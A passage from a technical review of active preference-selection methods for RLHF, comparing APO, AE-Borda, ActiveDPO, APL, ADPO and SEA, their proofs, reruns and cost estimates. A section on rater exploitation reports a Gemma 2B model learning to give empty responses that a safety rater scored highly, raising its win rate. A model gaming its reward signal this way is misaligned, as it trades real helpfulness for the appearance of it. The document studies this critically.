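Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that random prompts can lead to a bad model however well the learner picks the responses. Their example has $N$ prompts with two responses each, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features. All but one of the prompts are alike. The true weights, and the better response's features minus the worse one's, are:

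$$\theta_* = \alpha\begin{pmatrix}1/2\\ \sqrt3/2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad z_{\text{ordinary}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad z_{\text{odd}} = \begin{pmatrix}-1/2\\ \sqrt3/2\end{pmatrix}$$

On every prompt, the better response's reward is $\alpha/2$ higher. Comparisons on ordinary prompts give information about only the first feature. If the learner is trained only on these prompts, and the better response always wins, its best estimate puts all the weight on that feature. It then predicts a difference of $-\alpha/2$ on the odd prompt and picks the worse response.

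Das and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $2\ln(N-1)$. With 1,000 prompts and 50 comparisons, the learner ends up in this position about 90% of the time and loses 6.9 points of reward on the odd prompt. A learner that looked for untested features would reach the odd prompt by its second comparison. The better response has a 99.8% chance of winning both times, and the estimate would then equal $\theta_*$.

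The size of the failure depends on how performance is measured. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the loss is only 0.007. Random sampling would also reach the odd prompt after 1,000 comparisons on average. The example is therefore a reason to choose prompts actively when a rare mistake would be serious, but it is weak evidence about the average win rates that most experiments report.

### The prompt whose best response is least certain

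Mehta and colleagues had already proposed a rule for choosing prompts. They call the problem an *active contextual dueling bandit* and grade the final policy on its worst prompt. Their algorithm, AE-Borda, gives each response a *Borda score* $f(x,y)$, which is its chance of beating a response drawn uniformly at random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest Borda score also has the highest reward.

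The learner keeps an upper bound $\overline f$ and a lower bound $\underline f$ on every score and picks the prompt

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\Big[\max_y \overline f(x,y) - \max_y \underline f(x,y)\Big]$$

The first term is the highest score that any response to the prompt might have. The second is the score the learner can already count on. Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each:

| Prompt | Response | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap for the prompt |
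|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| 1 | B | 0.20 | 0.85 | |
| 2 | C | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 |
| 2 | D | 0.40 | 0.70 | |

The learner picks prompt 2, even though B has the most uncertain score. On prompt 1 it can already get 0.80 by choosing A, and no response could improve on that by more than 0.10. On prompt 2 it then pairs C, which has the highest upper bound, with a randomly chosen response.

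When the comparisons run out, the policy answers each prompt with the response that had the highest lower bound in any round. Because the learner always worked on the prompt with the widest gap, shrinking that gap limits the shortfall on every other prompt too. With probability $1-\delta$, the worst shortfall is at most of order

$$\frac{L_1}{\sqrt T}\Big(B + \Phi_T\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\Big)$$

Here $B$ limits how complicated the reward and the Borda score can be, $L_1$ converts differences in score into differences in reward, and $\Phi_T$ is the most that $T$ observations could reveal about the reward. $\Phi_T$ grows as $d\log T$ for a weighted sum of $d$ features, and as $(\log T)^{d+1}$ for a common family of smooth functions in $d$ dimensions. With ten dimensions and a million comparisons, $(\log T)^{d+1}/\sqrt T$ is about 3.5 billion, so the bound is uninformative.

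Das and colleagues object to the assumption that the reward and the Borda score belong to the same simple class of functions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Borda score (the chance of beating a random opponent) generally isn't a weighted sum of them. Mehta and colleagues checked part of the assumption on 1,000 random reward functions per setting. When both prompts and responses varied, the Borda score was simpler than the reward function in at least 89% of cases.

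They also simulated problems with one-dimensional prompts and responses. AE-Borda had lower regret than a version that chose responses the same way but drew prompts at random, which is direct evidence for the prompt rule. To run it on language models, they had to replace almost every step:

| Step | Version with the proof | Version run on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the score | Regression based on similar past cases | Reward implied by a DPO policy |
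| Setting the bounds | Width from the theorem | Four times the spread under dropout |
| Searching for prompts | All prompts, one per round | The top 32 of 96 random prompts |
| Searching for a first response | All responses | Samples from the current policy |
| Drawing the opponent | Uniformly from all responses | From the reference policy |
| Choosing the final policy | Highest lower bound from any round | The trained model itself |

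The tests covered eight combinations of three models, from GPT-2 to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, and four datasets. Two of the datasets were existing sets of helpfulness dialogues and Reddit posts, and Mehta and colleagues added requests for haikus and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* GPT-4o-mini acted as the rater, and GPT-4o judged the results. Mehta and colleagues report gains of more than 13% over random selection, mostly late in training, but caution that the results are noisy because they could run only a few repetitions. The baseline drew both prompts and responses at random, so these tests, unlike the simulations, don't show how much the choice of prompts contributed.

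The quiz questions tested whether the model would leave an answer blank when it didn't know, since raters preferred a correct answer to a blank and a blank to a wrong answer. With active selection, the model did this more often on questions it would have got wrong, but still rarely. Its win rate did not improve significantly.

### The most uncertain pair in the pool

The algorithm of Das and colleagues, APO, searches all prompts for the two responses whose difference in reward is least certain:

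$$(x_t, y_t, y_t') = \arg\max_{x,\,y,\,y'} \big\|\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big\|_{H_t^{-1}}$$

This is the ellipsoid width from linear dueling bandits, with past comparisons weighted as in the Laplace approximation. In the example above, APO would probably compare A with B, because it does not account for how much the result could improve the best choice.

The rule is closely related to *D-optimal design*, a classical method for planning experiments that maximizes the determinant of a matrix like $M_t$. Adding a pair with feature difference $z$ multiplies the determinant of $M_t$ by $1+\|z\|^2_{M_t^{-1}}$, so the widest pair gives the largest immediate increase. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes several recent adaptations of this design to preference data.

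Das and colleagues prove that APO's worst shortfall falls as $1/\sqrt T$ if the reward is linear in known features and the Bradley-Terry model holds. Their bound contains only the square root of a factor that can grow exponentially with the problem's parameters, whereas the full factor multiplies Mehta and colleagues' bound. A factor of 150 therefore shrinks to about 12.

*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear reward model with a neural network. Its algorithm, Neural-ADB, picks the prompt by APO's rule, using the network's gradients as features. It then pairs the response the network scores highest with an exploratory opponent, as in neural dueling bandits. This addresses a weakness of APO, which may compare two responses already known to be poor.

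They claim that the worst shortfall falls as $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$, where $\tilde d$ is the effective dimension. However, the supporting Theorem 1 can't be right as printed. It should require comparisons to keep testing every feature, but the printed condition only sets an upper limit on how much the comparisons vary. Suppose one comparison tested warmth and the next 10,000 tested only accuracy. With standard settings, the theorem would put the remaining confidence width for warmth at about 0.01, when the true width is 0.71. Requiring a minimum amount of variation in every direction would repair the theorem, but a network with more weights than comparisons can't meet that requirement because some directions always go untested.

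*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies the width to the language model being trained. It uses the gradient of DPO's implicit reward as the features of a response. To keep the matrix manageable, it takes gradients only for low-rank adapters, which have 1% to 2% as many weights as the model, and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. The projection roughly preserves the similarity between gradients and shrinks the matrix to 67 million entries.

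| Method | Version with the proof | Version run |
|---|---|---|
| APO | Linear reward, one pair per round | A modified algorithm that picks batches, on GPT-2 and Gemma 2B |
| Neural-ADB | Fully connected network, one pair per round | Problems derived from synthetic preference data |
| ActiveDPO | Very wide, fully connected network with full gradients and an extra penalty in the loss | Language models with compressed adapter gradients and ordinary DPO, in batches of 50 |

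ActiveDPO's theorem is also weaker than the other two. It uses the neural dueling-bandit analysis to bound the error in an estimated reward difference, but it does not bound the number of comparisons needed to learn a good policy. Lin and colleagues argue that its conclusions carry over to transformers.

If the learner fills a batch with the 50 widest pairs, many of them may test the same thing. To reduce this overlap, ActiveDPO updates the matrix after each pick, before the rater has answered. It can do this because the width depends only on which pairs the learner has chosen, not on which response won. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) instead adds a bonus for prompts that make the selected set more varied. Mehta and colleagues take the top of the ranking without correcting for overlap.

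In each round of Lin and colleagues' experiments, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the learner chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs to be labelled. The prompts came from Reddit summarisation and long-form question answering, and the models had two to seven billion parameters. ActiveDPO generally reached higher rewards than random selection, APO and APL (a simpler method described below), though in one case the rewards were similar by the last round. The same kind of reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the scores measure how well each method's responses matched that kind of model's ratings, not human preferences.

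Another problem with the APO comparison is that ActiveDPO generated new responses while APO kept its original ones. Lin and colleagues say they varied only the selection rule, but they note this difference in a footnote. Some of ActiveDPO's advantage over APO may therefore come from fresher responses.

Response length can also distort the selection. Lin and colleagues rescale every gradient to the same norm, which improved results on question answering but made little difference on summaries. They say when describing the method that the rule favours short responses without rescaling, but when discussing the experiments they say it favours long ones. The second explanation seems more likely for DPO, since the implied reward adds up terms for every token. In either case, a width computed from raw gradients partly measures response length instead of missing knowledge.

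Using the model's own gradients makes sense if different models need different data, and Lin and colleagues found some evidence that they do. They trained two copies of Gemma 2B on different example responses and then trained both on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest.

### Looking for confident mistakes

Computing gradient widths requires a backward pass through the model for every candidate. The *margin*, which is the difference between the rewards that a DPO policy implies for the two responses, is a criterion that takes less compute. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a method called APL, which no theorem supports. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each of a few thousand prompts. The learner sends the 128 pairs with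 the largest margins to the rater, then retrains the starting model on all comparisons so far.

A large margin means that the policy is confident, so the rater will often agree with it, and the method relies on the pairs where the rater disagrees. DPO weights each update by the policy's predicted probability that the losing response would win. A pair predicted at 95% therefore gets a weight of 0.95 if the policy was wrong and 0.05 if it was right, while a pair predicted at 50% always gets 0.5. Based on this weight alone, confident pairs produce larger updates on average only if the policy gets more than half of them wrong. Other factors, such as larger differences between the two responses, could still favour confident pairs.

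Muldrew and colleagues also tested the *predictive entropy*, a measure of how varied the policy's responses to a prompt are. They trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews positively and a Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. Both had about 800 million parameters, and GPT-4 acted as rater and judge. These are the average win rates over nine runs:

| Task | Comparisons | Random | Entropy | Margin | Both |
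|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The selection methods start equal because the policy is identical to the reference policy before training, so every margin is zero. After that, choosing by margin helped, while entropy alone did little. On film reviews, combining the two reached 89% with 512 comparisons, slightly above what random selection reached with 768. That is about a third fewer comparisons, though the task was easy and the models were very small.

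The benefit may not last as the policy improves. A post hoc analysis by Muldrew and colleagues found that the margin rule selected many confident mistakes. Better policies should make fewer of these mistakes, which Lin and colleagues give as the likely reason APL did poorly in the later rounds of their own tests.

### Deciding whether to ask

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) take prompts at random and let the learner skip questions. In their theoretical algorithm, APPO, the learner receives a prompt and draws the first response uniformly at random. It then picks the second response with the best optimistic estimate against the first. If the width for this pair is below a threshold $\Gamma$, the learner uses the pair without asking the rater. Otherwise it redraws the second response from its current policy, asks the rater and updates.

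The guarantee rests on a smallest gap $\Delta$. On every prompt, each response that isn't the best must fall short of the best by at least $\Delta$. With a low enough threshold, the estimates in the skipped rounds are off by less than $\Delta$, so the optimistic choice has to be the best response. Mistakes can then occur only in rounds where the learner asks, and there are a limited number of those. For $d$ known features and a linear reward, Ji and colleagues prove

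$$\text{regret} = \tilde O\big(d^2/\Delta\big), \qquad \text{questions} = \tilde O\big(d^2/\Delta^2\big)$$

Neither bound grows with the number of rounds. The regret counts only the response the learner meant to be good, not its random opponent. But the learner must know $\Delta$, which would be tiny for text because a slight rewording can make a response only marginally worse. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the bound on questions. The constants are also enormous. With ten features, rewards between −1 and 1 and a gap of 0.5, even the highest threshold that the proof permits allows about nine billion questions.

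The practical version, ADPO, shares little with APPO beyond the idea of a threshold:

| Step | APPO (proved) | ADPO (run) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pairs | Responses chosen by the learner | An existing dataset |
| Reward | Linear in known features | Implied by the language model |
| When to ask | The width is large | The margin is small |
| When not asking | No update | Training on the model's own prediction |

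Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover ADPO. They print its rule with the two cases reversed, but their results show that it requests a label when the margin is below the threshold. With their threshold of 1.5, ADPO requests a label unless the model gives one response at least an 82% chance of winning.

ADPO thus asks about the pairs that APL would skip. Neither method measures epistemic uncertainty, because a margin doesn't depend on how much evidence supports it. Four kinds of pairs show the difference from the width rules:

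| Predicted chance for one response | Similar past comparisons | APL | ADPO | APO and ActiveDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Many | Asks | Skips | Skip |
| 95% | None | Asks | Skips | Ask |
| 50% | Many, evenly split | Skips | Asks | Skip |
| 50% | None | Skips | Asks | Ask |

The second row is the most dangerous for ADPO. If the model is confident but wrong, ADPO uses the wrong answer as a label and reinforces the mistake.

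Ji and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model on a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs and counted how many labels each method used:

| Training | Labels used | Average of six benchmarks | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
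| ADPO without its own labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 | 41.39–41.79 | 28.73–29.26 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that ADPO beats DPO with about half the labels, but stopping DPO early, at about half the labels, lowered its score by just 0.06 points. When ADPO skipped confident pairs without labelling them itself, it scored below early-stopped DPO despite using more labels. These results give no evidence that ADPO chose better pairs to label. Its gain came from training on its own predictions, and TruthfulQA accounts for all of it. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged 61.7 and DPO 62.0. With the lower confidence threshold, the model labelled about three-quarters of the pairs itself, and its maths score fell well below its starting score.

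## Do the reported gains hold across methods, model sizes and raters?

The groups that designed the methods have reported nearly all the savings so far, and each group chose its own models, prompts and rater. The percentages from different papers therefore can't be used to rank the methods. Experiments that run several methods in the same setup are more informative, especially when the group running them did not invent the methods.

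### SEA's rerun of XPO and APL

Liu and colleagues compared SEA with two earlier methods: XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss, and APL, which selects the pairs that the policy ranks most confidently for labeling. Each method trained the same Pythia models on the same Reddit summaries, with three runs per setting. The policy changed about 390 times, whereas the original XPO and APL experiments had only a few rounds.

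XPO finished slightly ahead of passive online DPO with the one-billion-parameter model but behind it with the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. APL needed clearly fewer comparisons than passive exploration at the smallest size, but this advantage shrank as the models grew and had almost disappeared at 6.9 billion parameters. SEA did best at every size and reached a given win rate with between a fifth and half as many comparisons as passive exploration. It also beat passive exploration with two other loss functions, IPO and SLiC, though by much less than with DPO.

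This is a useful test of XPO and APL, but it comes from the paper that proposed SEA. That paper tuned the ensemble's penalty but ran XPO and APL with the settings recommended in their original papers, which were meant for a few large rounds. For example, XPO's original schedule phased the bonus out over three rounds and has no obvious counterpart over 390 updates. SEA also trains on pseudo-labels, so the saving of two to five times comes from the whole system, not only from its choice of pairs.

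### Reruns by other groups

Li and colleagues, who proposed the GEB bonus, compared three older bonuses with DPO. These are the differences in win rate from DPO, in percentage points, from one run each:

| Bonus | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| SELM | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| VPO | +0.2 | −1.5 |

None of the three beat DPO on both models. XPO and SELM push down the probabilities of nearly the same responses, yet each beat DPO on the model where the other did worse than DPO. DPO's win rate varied by about a point when Li and colleagues repeated its runs, so all six differences from DPO could be due to chance.

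APL has been tested more. Lin and colleagues found that it did well with the two-billion-parameter Gemma model but worse than random selection with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the most extensive test, *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions. The raters ranged from DeBERTa, a small reward model, to GPT-5. In one arm, they judged random pairs of responses. In the other, they judged pairs chosen by APL, which first picked the prompts with the most varied responses and then the pairs with the largest margins. The current policy wrote the candidate responses in both arms.

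Besides the win rate against the starting model, Oh and colleagues measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. These are the harmlessness results for their weakest rater and for GPT-5-mini, averaged over three runs:

| Rater | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
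| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |

With GPT-5-mini as the rater, random selection beat APL on all three models, once by 19 points. Two more raters gave mixed results. Across the 12 combinations of rater and model, APL had the higher average win rate in six and random selection in the other six.

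APL looks much better in two of the DeBERTa rows, but the results there varied widely between runs. For Llama 3.2 with random selection, the standard deviation of the win rate was 39 points. Two runs near 96% and one near 29% would produce this average and spread. Oh and colleagues attribute such results to single runs in which the model collapsed, and suggest that APL may prevent collapses in fragile models. They present this mainly as an effect on Gemma 2B, although it is just as large for Llama 3.2 in their own figures.

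The evidence for this protective effect is thin. It appears in only three of the 12 harmlessness settings. The third is Gemma 2B with a safety-focused reward model called Beaver. If one run collapsed in each of the three settings and the method made no difference, all three collapses would occur in the random runs one time in eight.

The studies together suggest that APL helps small models and loses its advantage on larger or newer ones:

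| Study | Model | Rater | APL against random or passive selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-2 and Pythia, 0.8B | GPT-4 | Better |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia 1B | Reward model | Better |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Reward model | Almost the same |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Reward model | Better |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Reward model | Worse |
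| Oh and colleagues | Three models, 1.7B to 3B | GPT-5-mini | Worse |
| Oh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Three GPT-5 models | No clear advantage |

The Pythia rows are the clearest evidence on size because these models belong to one family. Oh and colleagues propose that modern models already contain most of what preference training needs to bring out, so almost any pair of their responses will work for training, but they didn't test this directly. Lin and colleagues add in a footnote that selection methods tend to perform alike on larger models and on noisy data. If so, active selection would have less of an advantage in practice, where developers would have large models and noisy human raters.

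But these null results mostly concern APL, which doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. SEA and the 2026 system by Asghari and colleagues do measure it, using ensembles, and the papers introducing them still report clear gains at about seven and nine billion parameters. None of the reruns here includes either system. The closest thing to an outside test of their selection rules is *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs for DPO, though the candidates came from 30 fixed models.

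### How realistic are the raters?

SEA's main rater never chooses at random, whereas the two people who judged the same summaries for *Human or Synthetic?* agreed on only 60% of them. If each departed from a shared view equally often, they would each have done so about 28% of the time. Their answer to a question with two equally likely answers would then provide about 0.15 bits of information, compared with one bit from a rater who never errs.

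By this rough estimate from only 50 pairs, SEA would need several times as many human comparisons as simulated ones to learn the same thing. Passive exploration would also need more, so the ratio between the two might stay about the same.

To test the methods with a less predictable rater, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini as the rater and a one-billion-parameter policy. The two rival methods, APL and XPO, reversed their earlier order. APL learned fast at first, but passive online DPO eventually overtook it. XPO was unstable early on but finished ahead of passive online DPO. SEA still learned fastest and ended highest. This is encouraging for SEA, but the result comes from one small model on one task, and the curves were noisier than before.

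Rater errors could explain why APL fell behind. If the policy is wrong on 5% of the pairs that it ranks most confidently, and the rater picks the wrong response 5% of the time, the rater will contradict the policy on 9.5% of these pairs. The rater will be wrong in half of those cases. DPO gives these contradictions the most weight. As the policy improves, its mistakes become rarer and the rater's become a larger share of what APL collects. Liu and colleagues didn't measure this, so it remains a conjecture.

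The raters in the two Google DeepMind experiments choose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner also assumes, so the learner's noise model is correct by construction. Each rater has a single reward function, so all the disagreement comes from chance.

Human raters disagree partly because their preferences differ consistently. One may always dislike long answers while another prefers them. If an annotation vendor gave each batch of 64 comparisons to one person, a policy that updates after every batch could drift towards that person's taste and then towards the next one's. Offline training avoids this because everyone's answers are mixed before training starts. None of the simulations here tests for this drift, but it would be easy to test by giving different batches to simulated raters with different preferences.

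No study discussed here compares active with passive exploration using live human raters. Even Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteer study left out random questions.

### Better answers or a better-exploited rater?

In most of these experiments, the rater that supplies the comparisons also scores the trained policy. Testing on new prompts guards against memorised answers, but it doesn't show whether the policy has learned to exploit the rater's mistakes.

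In one extreme case that Oh and colleagues found, Gemma 2B's responses became shorter and shorter as it was trained with the Beaver rater. After 300 steps, 15 of 16 sampled responses were empty, and from step 500 all of them were. Over the same period, the win rate rose from 50% to more than 70%. An empty response can't be harmful, which may be why this rater scored it highly. In another case, a Llama 3.2 model trained with DeBERTa was asked what naphthalene does and replied with a remark about an election.

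A more efficient learner still has this problem. If a rater favours empty responses, a learner that needs a tenth as many comparisons may learn that preference ten times sooner. Detecting the preference requires a second judge or a test with known answers.

Li and colleagues evaluated GEB with both the rater used in training and GPT-4, and the results were mixed. On Llama 3, one variant had the highest win rate under the training rater, at 75.0% against 73.1% for DPO. But when GPT-4 judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2, that variant scored 24.9 and DPO scored 25.7. The other two variants beat DPO under both judges, and all three solved 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points more of the MATH-500 problems than DPO did. Some of the improvement therefore seems real, but the ranking of the variants depends on the judge.

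Asghari and colleagues report no such check for the 2026 system. Their simulated rater provides both the training comparisons and the win rates. They include a maths problem about a walker's speed, where offline RLHF makes an algebra mistake and answers 33.33 km, while their system correctly answers 50 km. But they chose their examples for being simple and extreme, so this one can't show how often the answers became more accurate.

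### The thousandfold projection

To project a thousandfold saving, Asghari and colleagues fitted the same curve to the win rates of offline RLHF and of their own system:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $w(n)$ is the win rate after $n$ comparisons, $a$ is the number of comparisons at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ sets how fast the gap to 100% shrinks. With $b = 0.3$, for instance, each doubling of $n$ removes about 19% of that gap.

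The saving comes from finding how many offline comparisons, $m$, would give the same win rate as $n$ comparisons with the new system. Setting the two curves equal gives

$$m = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{new}}}\right)^{b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{off}}}$$

Asghari and colleagues don't state the fitted constants, but their two headline results imply the exponent. About $n = 20{,}000$ comparisons match $m = 200{,}000$ offline ones, and one million are projected to match one billion. So $m$ grows 5,000-fold when $n$ grows 50-fold, and the exponent is $\ln 5000/\ln 50 \approx 2.2$. Under the same formula, the projected ratio $m/n$ grows without limit and would reach about 15,000 at ten million comparisons.

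Offline RLHF was run on at most 200,000 comparisons, so the projection extends its curve 5,000 times past the data. At that distance, small errors in the fit have large effects. If both curves stay fixed at the measured match and only the offline exponent changes, the result is:

| Offline exponent $b_{\text{off}}$ | Offline comparisons that match one million | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | 240 million | 240 times |
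| As implied by the headline figures | 1 billion | 1,000 times |
| 20% lower | 8.4 billion | 8,400 times |

The curve's shape is also an assumption. The curve approaches a win rate of 100%, which would require the rater to prefer the trained policy's response on practically every prompt. But the trained policy can at best tie on some prompts, such as a question with a one-word answer that the starting policy already gives. If 4% of prompts were like this, and ties count as half a win, the win rate could never exceed 98%, and both curves would have to depart from the formula before reaching that level.

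The projected saving also depends on the baseline, offline RLHF, which in the projection collects a billion comparisons between responses from a policy that never improves. A developer with that much feedback would retrain the policy from time to time, as in periodic RLHF, which did much better than offline RLHF in the measured range. A projection against periodic RLHF would be more relevant to that developer and would presumably show a smaller saving.

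Outsiders can't easily check the projection or the measurements behind it. Asghari and colleagues write that they did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce their results. They used prompts from an internal collection and don't say how many times they repeated each run. Since the thousandfold saving depends on an untested curve, it is better read as a hypothesis about how the two methods scale.

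### Costs that comparison counts leave out

Active methods need fewer comparisons partly because they use more computation. SEA generates 20 candidate summaries per post, including for posts that get pseudo-labels. If passive exploration needs 50,000 comparisons, it generates 100,000 summaries. The SEA paper estimates that SEA would need 10,000 to 25,000 comparisons to reach the same win rate. It would generate roughly 280,000 to 700,000 summaries in doing so. ActiveDPO, Lin and colleagues' method, computes gradients for 60 responses per comparison. Scoring candidates with an ensemble adds less computation.

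Oh and colleagues measured 181 seconds for one APL cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. They conclude that a slowdown of 20 times is hard to justify, but this depends on whether the rater is a human or a language model. At an assumed price of ten dollars per GPU-hour, the extra time costs about 48 cents. If a cycle covers one training batch of 64 comparisons, human ratings would cost at least $83 at the rates in *Human or Synthetic?*, while ratings from a language model would cost between 64 cents and $1.28. With human raters, saving one comparison in a hundred would be enough to cover the extra computing cost. However, APL saved no comparisons in these tests, which is a stronger objection to it than the slowdown.

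Online training also needs special software and hardware. Liu and colleagues' software processes a batch up to 2.5 times faster than a public alternative, but their experiments still took the equivalent of about two years of computing on one A100 GPU. They used eight GPUs to run and train the policy, and 16 more to run the simulated rater for all their experiments. Human raters would make those 16 unnecessary, but the other eight would be idle most of the time while the raters answered, unless the developer could use them for something else.

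Tuning may be the largest source of comparisons that the reported gains leave out. Asghari and colleagues developed their algorithms by trial and error, which is practical when a simulator supplies the comparisons. With human raters, a developer can collect one offline dataset and reuse it for every trial. An online system collects comparisons of responses from its current policy, so each trial run needs new ones. Nine trial runs of 20,000 comparisons and a final one would use 200,000, as many as the offline method it was meant to improve on. A developer could tune the system on a simulated rater before switching to people, but none of these studies tests whether the settings would carry over.

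## Why do the proofs not cover the systems that were built?

A theorem about exploration applies only under certain conditions on the raters, the reward and the computation. SEA and Asghari and colleagues' 2026 system meet few of these conditions. The algorithms with proofs are simpler relatives of the two systems, and each proof relies on some of the following assumptions:

| Assumption in the theorems | SEA | 2026 system |
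|---|---|---|
| The reward is linear in fixed features, or the network is so wide that its features barely move | Small networks on a frozen backbone | Small networks on a backbone that keeps training |
| The learner has exact beliefs or a valid confidence set | 20 heads | 100 heads with random priors |
| The learner can search all possible responses | 20 candidates per prompt | 16 candidates per prompt |
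| The learner minimises its loss exactly in every round | A DPO step on the latest pairs | Gradient updates on the latest pairs |
| The set of policies contains the best one | Unknown | Unknown |
| The policy changes after every comparison | Every 128 comparisons | Every 64 comparisons |
| Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model | The main rater always picks the response it scores higher | True by construction |

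### What can go wrong when an assumption fails

The linear theorems come closest to a real system when training changes only the last layer of a language model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, describe this case with *linear softmax* policies, which reweight the reference policy according to a weighted sum of fixed features:

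$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\Big)$$

They cite some evidence that the features also stay nearly fixed when preference training changes the whole model. If the features do change, the learner's record of past comparisons goes out of date. Suppose 100 comparisons have tested a feature that tracks accuracy, and further training turns it into a mixture of accuracy and confident tone. The matrix $M_t$ still counts 100 tests, so the learner underestimates the uncertainty in the new feature's value. A similar problem affects the heads of the 2026 system as their backbone is trained.

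Exact beliefs and valid confidence sets cannot practically be computed for large networks. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that confidence bounds are typically infeasible to compute except in simple settings, such as a short list of options or a linear reward. A finite set of heads can miss possibilities that exact beliefs would include. Suppose exact beliefs give some rare style of answer a 5% chance of being the best. A learner that made a fresh draw from those beliefs each time would try this style about once in 20 draws. Ten heads drawn from the same beliefs would all miss it 60% of the time, and a learner that kept reusing them might then never try it. The chance that all the heads miss it falls to 36% with 20 heads and 0.6% with 100. Real heads are not exact draws, so the true risk could be higher or lower.

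An exact search over all responses would find the best one even if the policy almost never wrote it, but a shortlist would usually miss it. Exact minimisation is also a problem for XPO, because its exploration bonus makes the loss non-convex. According to Foster and colleagues, nobody knows whether this loss can be minimised in polynomial time, even for linear softmax policies and few responses. Gradient training may stop at a policy that fits the comparisons but isn't optimistic, in which case the proof no longer guarantees that the learner will try the responses that matter.

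Most of the theorems also assume that the best policy, or the true reward function, is among the candidates. Suppose raters like warmth in answers to personal questions but not in answers to technical ones. A reward model with a single weight for warmth can only average the two preferences. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that their results can be extended to such cases by adding an error term. More comparisons would not remove that term, because it comes from what the candidates cannot represent.

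XPO's theorem assumes that the learner refits the policy after every comparison, so a budget of 50,000 comparisons would require 50,000 refits. But Xie and colleagues ran three large rounds in their experiment. Batches also carry the risk noted earlier for ActiveDPO, that many pairs test the same thing even when all the prompts differ.

The last assumption is that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, a choice is certain only if the difference in reward is infinite. Theorems that assume bounded rewards therefore exclude SEA's main rater, whose choices are certain. When choices are nearly certain, the theorems' bounds can become so large that they are almost uninformative.

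### The cost of near-certain choices

XPO's error bound contains the factor $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. The error shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so the number needed for a given accuracy grows as $e^{4R}$. For $R = 5$, $e^{4R}$ is about $5 \times 10^8$. A range of 5 means that raters prefer the best response to the worst 99.3% of the time, which is plausible for any question with one correct answer.

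Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the factor to the shape of the sigmoid. The learner observes choices, but the theorem is about rewards. If the true probability of a choice is $p$, a small error in the estimated probability becomes an error in the reward difference of about

$$\text{reward error} \approx \frac{\text{probability error}}{p(1-p)}$$

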